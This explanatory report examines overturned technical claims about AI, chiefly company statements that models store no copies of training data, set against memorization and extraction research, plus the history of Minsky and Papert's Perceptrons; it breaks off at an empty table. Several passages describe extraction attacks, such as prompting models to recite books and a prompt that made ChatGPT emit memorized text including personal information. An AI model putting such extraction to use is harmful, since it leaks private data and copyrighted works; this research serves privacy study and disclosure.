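# Confident technical claims about AI that were later overturned, and what they shaped

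## How language models work and how a claim about them can fail

In 2023 Google told the US Copyright Office that an AI model contains "no copy of the training data". The Office did not accept this as a general rule. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), it wrote that text a model can reproduce without receiving it in the prompt "must exist in some form in the model's weights", the numbers set during training. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got nearly the whole book back.

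Since 2019, companies, researchers and commentators have made several confident technical claims about AI to courts, regulators and the public that later research overturned. Google's statement is one of them. Others are that language models are just autocomplete, that they cannot plan and, erring in the opposite direction, that they are no longer black boxes. A claim counts as overturned here if later evidence contradicts it in at least one sense in which people made it. Several of the claims are true in one sense and false in another, and telling the senses apart takes some knowledge of how a language model works.

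### From text to the next token

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a fixed structure and adjustable numbers called weights. The Copyright Office illustrates this with 2x + 5. Changing the 2 and the 5 to 4 and 7 keeps the structure but produces different outputs from the same inputs. A modern model has billions of weights, and training moves them from random starting values to useful ones.

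Because the function works on numbers, software first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and gives each its own number. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's software splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The pieces need not be meaningful units. GPT-3 received 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", and Millière and Buckner think this largely explains why such models struggled with arithmetic on long numbers.

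The main training task is next-token prediction. The model receives a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the passage gets a slightly higher probability. One of the Copyright Office's examples is a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" slightly more likely after "There are few". A Lemony Snicket novel has the line "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and training on that adjusts the same weights to favor "sights" instead. The largest Llama 2 model was trained on two trillion tokens, and with so much text, the weights mostly come to reflect regularities that many passages share.

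*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) works through a single prediction. Suppose the training data included plenty of fairy tales and the prompt is "once upon a". The model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, with "time" at 95%. All the other tokens share the remaining 5%, and "midnight" gets a small part of it because Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" opens with "Once upon a midnight dreary". Separate software, the sampling procedure, then picks a token. If it always takes the most likely one, it picks "time" on every run. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it picks another token in about one run in twenty, and a setting called temperature can make unlikely tokens more likely. The software appends the chosen token to the prompt, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

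Developers call this stage pre-training. In post-training, they train the model further, usually on much less data, for example by using worked answers to instructions or rewarding the answers that people prefer. This turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions. Researchers disagree about how much ability post-training adds. The Copyright Office cites one paper that attributes almost all of a model's knowledge to pre-training and another that calls this an oversimplification at best. The finished product also has parts outside the model, such as search tools and filters that block certain outputs. A filter can stop a passage from reaching the user, but it does not change the model's weights.

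### How a text can be in the weights without being a file

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Extraction is when a user intentionally gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it. Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation reveals memorization, but a model can memorize text that it never outputs. Memorization happens during training, while extraction and regurgitation happen when somebody uses the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, somewhat regret the term "memorization" because it sounds like a metaphor from a student's exam preparation, though it is a technical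 term in machine learning.

The image model Stable Diffusion memorized a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from its training data. When given her name, it produced a grainy but unmistakable version of that photograph. By contrast, when asked for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, ChatGPT's image generator produced a recognizable Vader in a scene that no training image shows. The second picture may still raise copyright issues, but the model combined things it had learned separately rather than reproducing any one item.

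A language model can reproduce text without storing it as a file. A computer keeps each file in its own stretch of storage, with an index of where each one is. A model has no index, because any training passage may shift any weight and any weight may contribute to many different outputs. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab looked for where models store the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, which most models of about seven billion weights complete word for word with "thank you very much". They replaced individual internal states with states from unrelated prompts and checked which replacements broke the quotation. The word "thank" depended on the Dursleys' name in the prompt, while "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" just before it. Prompts about "Mr and Mrs Weasley" or "the Dursley family" set off the same continuation. The models produced the sentence reliably even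 though it had no single location.

AI companies often describe the contents of the weights as statistical patterns or correlations. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept this description but argue that the weights can still contain copies, because a pattern can be arbitrarily specific. For example, "regarded" follows "widely" in the opening lines of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and a model that learns enough patterns of that kind contains the book. They think it doesn't matter that nobody can read the text by looking at the weights, since nobody can see a picture by looking at the numbers in a JPEG either. They concede that a JPEG has a standard decoder that always produces the picture, whereas there is no way to list what a model has memorized or to find the prompt that will bring it out.

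### Denials, inabilities and reductions

"Models hold no copies" is a universal denial, so one counterexample refutes it, provided the counterexample is shown to be genuine. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the use of extracted text as evidence, saying that with sufficiently exact instructions one could "find" a *New York Times* article in the measurements of a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information would then come from the instructions. They made the same point with ChatGPT, which repeated the opening monologue of *Star Trek* when they typed it in, and also repeated a parody about a diner that they had written themselves. Repeating a prompt is therefore not evidence that a model holds a copy. The Harry Potter extraction is different because it produced a book from a prompt of a few words, which could not have supplied the text.

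Chance is also unlikely to explain why a model reproduces a long passage. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. Even if a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, a 50-token passage has a probability of only about 0.5%, and a 100-token passage about 0.003%. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, a level that text almost never reaches unless the model has memorized it. By comparison, the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to be grammatical but meaningless. According to research cited by the U.S. Copyright Office, Llama 3 gave "green" a 20% chance after "Colorless" and each later word more than 90%, so the probability of the rest of the sentence after "Colorless" was more than one in seven.

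Predictability is harder to rule out as the reason a model reproduces a text. The Stanford AI Lab found that a model called Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations word for word, although the list occurred only once in its training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before training reached the list, also completed it, so the match did not come from memorizing the list.

A counterexample refutes only a universal claim. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But no known method guarantees that a model has memorized nothing from a given book it trained on, so that claim cannot be proved at present. Whether extraction refutes a denial also depends on what the speaker means by "copy". Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI in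 these lawsuits, told The Atlantic in *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) that he was unsure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for making a copy on request. Extracting a book's text refutes the claim that the text cannot be recovered, but not the claim that the model has no file with the book in it.

A model can fail a test of an ability it has, so failed tests are weaker evidence than they seem for claims such as "language models cannot plan". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A model may fail because of the format of the question, the way the software splits it into tokens, or a limit on the length of the answer. In one of the textbook's examples, which tests whether a model can follow another person's false belief,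 a model without post-training may be unable to reply in the required form but still give the right completion the higher probability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls the habit of reading every failure as a missing capacity "auxiliary oversight", and the human parallel is a student too nervous to show what she knows.

Researchers should treat a model's success on a test with the same suspicion. Millière and Buckner recall an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which converses perfectly by looking up replies people wrote in advance. A model that saw the test questions during training might be doing something similar. To refute the claim that a model cannot plan, researchers must either show it succeeding on problems whose answers it could not have looked up or use interpretability research, the study of what the parts of a trained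 model represent and compute, to show it planning as it works. One such success is enough to refute a literal "cannot", but refuting "cannot reliably" requires measuring how often the model succeeds.

A claim that a system cannot do something is better supported by an argument from how the system works than by a list of failed tests. Critics of next-token prediction, for example, often point out that a model writing one token at a time cannot go back and correct itself. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates that complaint from a second one, that a model can fail because of how it was trained. During training the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, and with that help it may never learn a task that requires looking ahead. Such an argument applies only to systems that fit its premises, however, and a developer can change how a model trains.

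The claim that a language model is "just autocomplete" can't be tested until someone says what "just" excludes. It may mean that pre-training rewards only next-token prediction, or that the model produces its answer one token at a time, and both are true. It may mean that the model only looks up which words tend to follow which, a factual claim about mechanism that research on the inside of models can refute. Very often the speaker means that a model therefore cannot reason or understand, which is a claim of inability and also needs evidence. This last inference is what Millière and Buckner call the "Redescription Fallacy", concluding that a system lacks a capacity because one can describe its workings in humbler terms. By the same reasoning, a chess program cannot play chess because it only adds and compares numbers. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts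 everything the reduction gets right about training but still thinks it underrates the models.

### Verdicts and degrees of influence

When later evidence counts against a claim, the claim may have been wrong from the start, right at the time, or unclear, or it may still be defensible. This report has a verdict for each of these four cases. It applies each verdict to a claim in a stated sense, so a sentence with more than one sense can receive two verdicts.

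| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False when made | Models of the time already contradicted the claim | "Nobody can recover training text from a language model", said in 2023, two years after researchers had published a way to do it |
| Outdated | The claim held for the models of its day and fails for later ones | "A language model can take in only a few hundred words at once": true of OpenAI's GPT-1, with its limit of 512 tokens, and false of the Llama 4 models of 2025, which accept a million or more |
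| Ambiguous | The claim is true in one ordinary sense and false or unsupported in another | "Language models are just next-token predictors" |
| Disputed | Informed people who know the evidence still disagree | "A model that has memorized a work is not itself a copy of it" |

Judges have reached different conclusions on the disputed example. Lemley and Cooper describe two decisions from November 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court found that Stable Diffusion did not incorporate copies of photographs from the agency Getty Images. The courts applied different laws to different models, so the rulings do not contradict each other outright.

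How much a claim mattered is separate from whether it was true. A claim mattered least if someone only asserted it to an official body, as Google did in its comment to the Copyright Office. It mattered more if the body repeated it as its own view, as the Office did with Cooper and Grimmelmann's account of memorization, including their remark that a model is not "a magical portal". It was decisive if the outcome depended on it. In the English case, the judge accepted Stability AI's position that its model stores no images, and Getty's argument that the model was itself an infringing copy failed for that reason.

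## The limits of perceptrons, 1969 to 1988

In the late 1950s, when neural networks had a few hundred units, researchers were already arguing about what the networks could not do. With funding from the US Office of Naval Research, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize patterns. After a press release in 1958, an Oklahoma newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about such machines. The theorems are correct, but the damaging ones apply only to restricted kinds of network. Many people in the field still took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Much of the evidence on how that happened comes from the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants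 for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991).

Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight output units. Each association unit had fixed input connections from at most 40 sensors. An output unit multiplied the signal from each association unit by a weight, added up the results and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Training adjusted only the weights into the output units, so researchers now call this a single-layer network. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of those weights solves a task, a simple correction rule will find a solution in a finite number of steps. Minsky at first did not believe the theorem. Once he accepted it, he began to worry about the tasks that no setting of the weights would solve.

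### Exclusive-or in four cases

The smallest such task is exclusive-or, which has two inputs and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single output unit receives the inputs directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. It can compute "and" if both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, because it then switches on only when both inputs are on. Exclusive-or puts four conditions on the weights. The last column of the table gives the output unit's total in a slightly larger network, explained below.

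| Inputs | Correct output | Condition on a single unit | Total with a hidden unit (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ | 0, so off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ | 1, so on |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ | 1, so on |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so off |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must exceed θ. This contradicts the last condition, which requires w₁ + w₂ to be at most θ. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

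Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output removes the contradiction. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. It then sends −2 to the output unit, which cancels the two inputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) use this network as their opening example in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. They credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough layer of hidden units can support any mapping from inputs to outputs.

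This was all known before 1969. Olazaran quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and stated that several layers could compute any function. According to Hawkins, nobody had a general rule for training the intermediate layers.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

The theorems in *Perceptrons* are about size, though textbook summaries often reduce the book to exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert let the association units compute any fixed functions of the retina. Without further limits, a perceptron can then recognize any pattern, because one association unit could compute the whole answer and the output unit could pass it on. Exclusive-or is trivial with an association unit connected to both inputs. Minsky and Papert therefore limited each association unit to a certain number of points (the perceptron's "order")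 or to points within a certain distance of each other, and asked which patterns a perceptron could still recognize.

Parity, the question of whether an odd number of points is black, extends exclusive-or to the whole retina. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute it only if at least one association unit receives input from every point. They also proved that for connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points an association unit must take in grows with the retina. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, the association units must each take in many hundreds of points.

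The short proof for perceptrons with a distance limit uses four figures, each of which one can picture as three long horizontal bars with a short stroke at each end. Each stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both strokes join the middle bar to the top, the bottom bar is loose, so the perceptron's total must stay at or below the threshold. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so the association units near the left end must raise the total above the threshold. Moving only the right stroke down also connects the figure, so the units near the right end must do the same. If both strokes move down, each end contributes the same increase as before, because no association unit reaches from one end to the other. The total therefore exceeds the threshold again, although the top bar is now loose. The arithmetic is the same as for exclusive-or, with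 the two ends of the figure as inputs.

The book also shows that, for some patterns, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. Minsky and Papert also thought Rosenblatt's learning theorem promised little in practice, because a real machine has finitely many weight settings and trying them all would also find a solution eventually. The learning rule's value therefore depends on how much faster it finds one. Other results were favorable to perceptrons. For example, a perceptron can recognize convex figures using association units that each check only three points.

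Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to networks with several trainable layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might yet discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks. The judgment was fair as a description of what anyone could then train. In 1962, Rosenblatt had listed the lack of an efficient training scheme for the earlier connections among his unsolved problems. Bernard Widrow, who ran a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

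### How the result became a verdict on the field

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that the single-layer machine had only ever been a "temporary handhold", which Minsky and Papert had mistaken for the final structure. He added that people cannot see parity either, since nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots. That is a good reply if the aim is to model human perception, but a weak one if it is to build a useful machine, because an ordinary computer program can easily determine both parity and connectedness. Block's case for larger networks rested mostly on their potential. Widrow thought that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it "couldn't do anything", and that the theorems had no bearing on the more complicated networks his group had studied.

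The broad reading prevailed, partly because of the book's tone. In their introduction, Minsky and Papert dismissed most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and described a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a "holistic" misconception. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later accused them of actively spreading sweeping conclusions about the field. Papert blamed readers more, writing in 1988 that AI researchers had appropriated the book as "a proof that neural nets were universally bad", although more than half of it reported things perceptrons could do. Both explanations can be true. In 1981, Minsky told *The New Yorker*, without complaining about the effect, that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

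The opinion about multilayer networks is now more notorious than the theorems. Garson O'Toole, who traces quotations, confirmed the "sterile" wording in *Quote Origin* (2026) and called the opinion "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The forecast was bad, but its authors had labeled it as intuition and asked others to test it.

### Backpropagation

A training example gives the correct output but does not specify what the hidden units should do. The early threshold units made this problem worse, because a small change to a weight usually left a unit's output the same and so didn't show which way to adjust the weight. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the threshold with a smooth curve, o = 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿ), where n is the unit's total input and o its output. With this curve, a small change to a weight slightly changes the error, and calculus gives the direction that reduces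 the error.

Their procedure, backpropagation, has two passes. In the forward pass, the network computes its outputs. In the backward pass, the procedure computes an error signal, δ, for each unit. For an output unit with output o and target t, δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o). For a hidden unit, the procedure multiplies the δ of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own o(1 − o). Each weight then changes by a small constant times the δ of the receiving unit times the output of the sending unit. With more layers, the procedure repeats the hidden-unit step for each one. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

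Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and it got stuck only twice. One successful run took 558 sweeps through the four cases. They also trained networks on parity with up to eight inputs. With four inputs, one network needed 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns, and its hidden units came to count how many inputs were off. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently developed similar methods by 1985. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), a short paper in *Nature*, presented back-propagation's ability to create useful new features as its advance over the perceptron's learning rule.

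This refuted the conjecture but not the theorems. The hidden units that count inputs for parity each depend on every input, as the parity theorem requires. Backpropagation also lacked the kind of convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had imagined, since it can settle on weights that give wrong answers but that no small change improves. Rumelhart and colleagues had only experience as evidence that this was rare. The claim that neural networks cannot compute exclusive-or was false when made, because researchers knew by 1961 how to do it with a hidden unit. The claim that nobody can train a multilayer network effectively is outdated.

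Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with the original text intact and a new prologue and epilogue. They wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969, and they doubted that successes on small problems would carry over to large ones. They had already warned in 1969 against experiments that ignore the limits that appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size". That warning applied fairly to parity with eight inputs, but developers have since used backpropagation to train language models with billions of weights.

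### Did the book end the funding?

A course page from The Open University reports that people often credit Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) with ending the perceptron's generous funding. It also describes a collapse of US government support for nearly all AI research. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert retold the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences. But he admitted that he and Minsky had acted partly because money and effort were going into misleading practical uses of neural networks.

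Two research groups had left neural networks before the book came out, which doesn't fit the usual story well. Widrow's group gave up on them around 1965, when it could not train networks with several layers and was having more success with adaptive antennas. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for a neural network machine called Minos ran out in the mid-1960s. The researchers turned to symbolic AI, in which computers manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and spent up to two years persuading ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund a robot. Charles Rosen, one of the group's leaders, recalled having to sell the project to people "who didn't like perceptrons".

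Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, and his case is the hardest to reconstruct. Marvin Denicoff, who helped fund AI research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran he knew for a fact that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book. He said the Office had only about $40,000 to $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions but wanted more practical results than Rosenblatt promised. Marshall Yovits, who had handled the grants earlier, thought a bigger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the day. Both men were speaking some twenty years later, and their accounts are hard to reconcile with a 1971 tribute in which a Cornell colleague, Richard O'Brien, remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that required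 research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, while still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak.

A wider collapse of AI research is also doubtful. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that membership of the main US computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. He thinks cuts at ARPA hurt mainly a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the field's memoirs. His figures cover AI as a whole, so they cannot show how neural network research fared. That research did shrink in the United States, though it stayed relatively strong in Europe.

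Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that the mathematics did not compel the broad reading of the book, which resulted instead from the rise of symbolic AI, by then the field with the institutions and the money. He is right about multilayer networks, but his interviews suggest that technical failure mattered as much as institutional power. Minsky's arguments may also have had some influence before 1969, since he had been making them at conferences and in print for about a decade. Minsky consulted for the Stanford Research Institute, which hired one of his former students to teach its staff the main programming language of symbolic AI.

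The field adopted the broad claim, by the measures used for the later claims, but there is no good evidence that the book was decisive for funding. The best-documented funding losses came before the book, and O'Brien gave another cause for the later loss. The book's reputation may well have kept money away from neural networks in the 1970s, as Grossberg's complaints suggest, but none of these accounts includes an example of an agency refusing a grant because of it. The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron, also helped pay for the 1985 report on backpropagation.

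## The claim that models hold no copies, 2019 to 2023

Fifty years after Minsky and Papert described the limits of other people's networks, companies began telling officials what their own networks could not do, and they had a legal reason to say it. On October 30, 2019, the US Patent and Trademark Office asked whether copyright law dealt adequately with AI that learns from large amounts of copyrighted material. OpenAI replied, in its *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence*, that training is fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. It acknowledged that developers must first copy the training data, sometimes including nearly whole works. But it cited a ruling in favor of Google's book search to argue that fair use depends on how much of the copied work becomes accessible to the public. That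 argument works only if the public cannot get the works back out of the model.

### What the companies told officials

In its main statement on this point, OpenAI limited its claim carefully, writing that "well-constructed AI systems generally do not regenerate" more than trivial portions of unaltered training data. It called infringing output an "unlikely accidental outcome" but said it could still happen through overfitting or because a developer intended it. In such cases, OpenAI said, the right remedy was a lawsuit over the output.

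OpenAI omitted the qualifiers elsewhere in the same comment. It wrote that nobody could read a particular webpage from the training data "by studying the AI system or its outputs". It also said that MuseNet, its music generator, could imitate an artist "without actually copying any part of any particular song".

OpenAI gave the technical reason in a footnote. A system that regenerated its training data would be overfitting, which OpenAI defined as failing to learn the patterns underlying the data. It compared an overfit language model to a program that can repeat any sentence it has heard but cannot produce a new one.

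The Copyright Office opened its own inquiry on August 30, 2023, with the notice *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), and the large AI companies responded that autumn. Google said without qualification that the model contains no copy, a claim that covered "text, images, or other formats". OpenAI wrote that its models "do not store copies" of what they learn from and attributed the opposite view to "a common and unfortunate misperception of the technology". Both passages appear in the reply to the Office from the News/Media Alliance (2023), a publishers' trade group. Meta also said that models do not store copyrighted data, as The Decoder reported in *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*.

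All three companies qualified this claim in other passages. Google could not rule out that a model's output might infringe copyright, though it thought this unlikely. OpenAI called the repetition of training works "a bug to be corrected". Meta cited a study in which one language model had memorized about one percent of its training data.

Ana Ramalho, Google's copyright counsel, made the claim without qualification at the World Intellectual Property Organization. In *WIPO Conversations on AI*, Ramalho said that a model "does not store copies" and that there is "no storage or collage or even tokenization of the training data". Taken literally, the remark about tokenization is wrong for ordinary language models, which train on tokens. Ramalho also concluded that models do not contain their data "for purposes of copyright law", a legal conclusion that doesn't follow from a description of weights.

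### Why the claim was plausible

The overfitting argument rests on a test that every developer runs, which measures the model's errors during training on data held back from it. While the model is learning general patterns, its errors fall on both the training data and the held-back data. Once it starts learning the peculiarities of individual training examples, its errors keep falling on the training data but rise on the held-back data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu et al., 2018) shows a large language model reaching this point after 16 passes over a small dataset. A developer can stop training before then, so a model that predicts new text well would seem to have learned the language and not the individual passages. Companies also have a commercial reason to want such a model, because people can already read the old text elsewhere.

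A separate argument is about size. According to a filing that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, developers trained the image model Stable Diffusion on about two billion captioned images. That leaves half a byte per image for each gigabyte of weights, so even a ten-gigabyte model would have only five bytes per image, about enough for a five-letter word. A photograph takes up many thousands of bytes, and no compression method can close a gap that wide. The argument is therefore right that a model of this size cannot hold most of its training images.

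It is a mistake to infer from the average how much a model stores about any one image. A model with the same average could store a few images in great detail and almost nothing specific about the rest. Suppose one gigabyte of weights held 100 images at 100,000 bytes each. Together they would take up ten million bytes, or 1% of the space, and the average left for the other two billion images would fall from 0.5 bytes to 0.495.

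Training also doesn't divide the space equally among examples. If the dataset contains a thousand copies of one photograph, the weights get a thousand adjustments toward the same picture. Images that occur once pull the weights in different directions, so the adjustments that accumulate are mostly toward what those images have in common. The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used, deliberately includes several copies of documents from favored sources such as Wikipedia and a large set of books.

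The size argument was weaker for text from the start. GPT-2, the language model OpenAI described to the Patent Office, had 1.5 billion weights and 40 gigabytes of training text. At four bytes per weight, the model takes up six gigabytes, or about one byte for every seven bytes of text. That is too little for a complete copy of the text but plenty for long passages.

### What researchers knew by 2019

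The first evidence against the overfitting argument came from image classifiers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. Random labels have no relation to the pictures, so a network can match them only by memorizing them. The table gives the results for one of the networks, Inception, which had about 1.65 million weights.

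| Labels during training | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% to 89%, depending on the settings |
| Random | 100% | 10%, the same as guessing |

On a much larger set, with a million pictures in a thousand categories, a network still learned 95% of the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that networks should have made many errors on the random labels if they were in effect too simple to memorize, which had been one explanation of why they do well on new data. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks memorized the wrong labels while still learning from the right ones. OpenAI could fairly have replied that remembering one of ten labels for a picture is very different from remembering a page of text.

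That reply does not work against *The Secret Sharer*, which first appeared in February 2018. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a small language model on the text. The model's roughly 600,000 weights took up much less space than the text. They stopped training when its errors on held-back text were lowest, so by the textbook test it had not overfitted. When they gave the model the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, it completed the number.

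In a second experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted a random nine-digit number in the training data. Of the billion numbers they could have planted, the model gave this one the highest probability. The scores in their table imply that it was about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

Testing on held-back text could not have revealed the memorization, because it measures how well a model predicts new text on average, and one memorized sentence hardly affects an average. The memorization also began early in training, well before the model reached its best performance, so stopping sooner did not solve the problem. Dropout, a common technique against overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, was not enough either. Only differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the weights, eliminated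 the problem, and it made the models somewhat less accurate. In its footnote on overfitting, OpenAI mentions differential privacy as a way to make outputs provably distinct from the training data, but it doesn't say in the comment that it had used the method for GPT-2.

Both papers were public before OpenAI wrote to the Patent Office. Two of the second paper's five authors worked at Google, and the paper describes using its test on Smart Compose, the company's tool for completing sentences in emails.

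### Extraction from 2020 to 2023

Experiments with planted secrets did not show whether a large commercial model had memorized real text. Nicholas Carlini, who also helped lead much of the later research, describes a test of this in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025). In 2020 he and several co-authors ran GPT-2 with no meaningful prompt and searched the web by hand for 1,800 of the passages it produced. They confirmed that 600 were memorized training text. OpenAI had released GPT-2 before commenting to the Patent Office, so the model it described there already contained those passages.

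The 600 is only the number the researchers confirmed before they stopped, though people have since cited it as the total. They were studying privacy, and once they had shown that a model can leak some of its training data, finding more would have added little.

A 2022 study by Carlini's group found that larger models memorized more of their training data. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers ran the same test on models trained on different data, and larger versions of those did not reproduce more of the text. Models were also more likely to memorize passages that occurred more often in the training data, although they memorized some that occurred only a few times. The researchers recovered much more text when they prompted a model with about 500 words of the original context than with 50, so failing to bring out a passage with a short prompt is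 weak evidence that the model has not memorized it.

In January 2023 the researchers tested Stable Diffusion. They chose 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each. They counted a picture as memorized only if it matched a training image almost pixel by pixel, and found 109. One was the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. The size argument could never have ruled this out, because a model too small to store two billion images can still store a hundred or so.

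All of this was public when the companies filed their comments with the Copyright Office in October 2023. On November 28, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a result about ChatGPT, and eight days later the News/Media Alliance quoted it against Google and OpenAI. The researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, had found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT output memorized text with high probability. Earlier experiments had mostly used models without post-training, and one might have hoped that training a model to behave as a helpful assistant would stop it from reciting. Carlini writes that ChatGPT's rate was much higher than that of earlier models, and that the team could not explain why. Almost all of the text was boilerplate that appears on many websites, but it also included personal information.

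### The reply that memorization is rare

In the second round of comments, OpenAI told the Copyright Office that models can memorize training data "on rare occasions". It called this "a bug, not a feature" and said developers try to prevent both memorization and verbatim output.

The claim that copying is "rare" has some support for ordinary use. The 2022 study noted that GitHub's programming assistant Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". But the rate depends on the denominator. One court filing gave it as 109 Stable Diffusion images out of all 175 million pictures the researchers had generated. Carlini objects that the 175 million comes from repeating the experiment 500 times for each image, so the denominator should be 350,000. That makes the rate 500 times higher, at about 0.03%. Even this isn't an estimate of how much the model has memorized, because the researchers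 looked only for cases that nobody could dispute, not looser resemblances.

Meta's one percent figure has a similar problem, because one percent of a very large dataset may not be trivial, as the U.S. Copyright Office observed. The study found that the language model GPT-J had memorized at least one percent of the Pile, which contains more than 200 million documents. A low rate is also little comfort to an author whose book was memorized, and researchers have since extracted nearly whole books from models.

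Calling memorization a "bug" describes what developers want rather than what training does. Carlini distinguishes the goal of training from its objective, the quantity that the training algorithm improves. Nobody's goal is a model that reproduces its training images, but the objective of a model like Stable Diffusion is to reconstruct those images from versions with added noise. A language model's objective is to predict the next token, and memorizing a passage is one way to do that well. Some researchers suspect that some memorization helps a model perform better on new data. If so, developers may not be able to remove the bug without making the model perform worse on new data.

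The companies' opponents also overstated the evidence. The News/Media Alliance described models as "infested and overrun" with these bugs, but a collection of mostly boilerplate text does not show that. In its reply, the Authors Guild (2023) argued that chatbots had clearly memorized books because they produced identical passages, accurate paraphrases, character names and story lines. Identical passages are good evidence if they are long enough, but a model could have learned the names and plots from reviews and summaries.

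### Which statements were false when made

The table gives a verdict on each of the main statements, with the evidence that was public when the company made it.

| Statement | Sense | Evidence public at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
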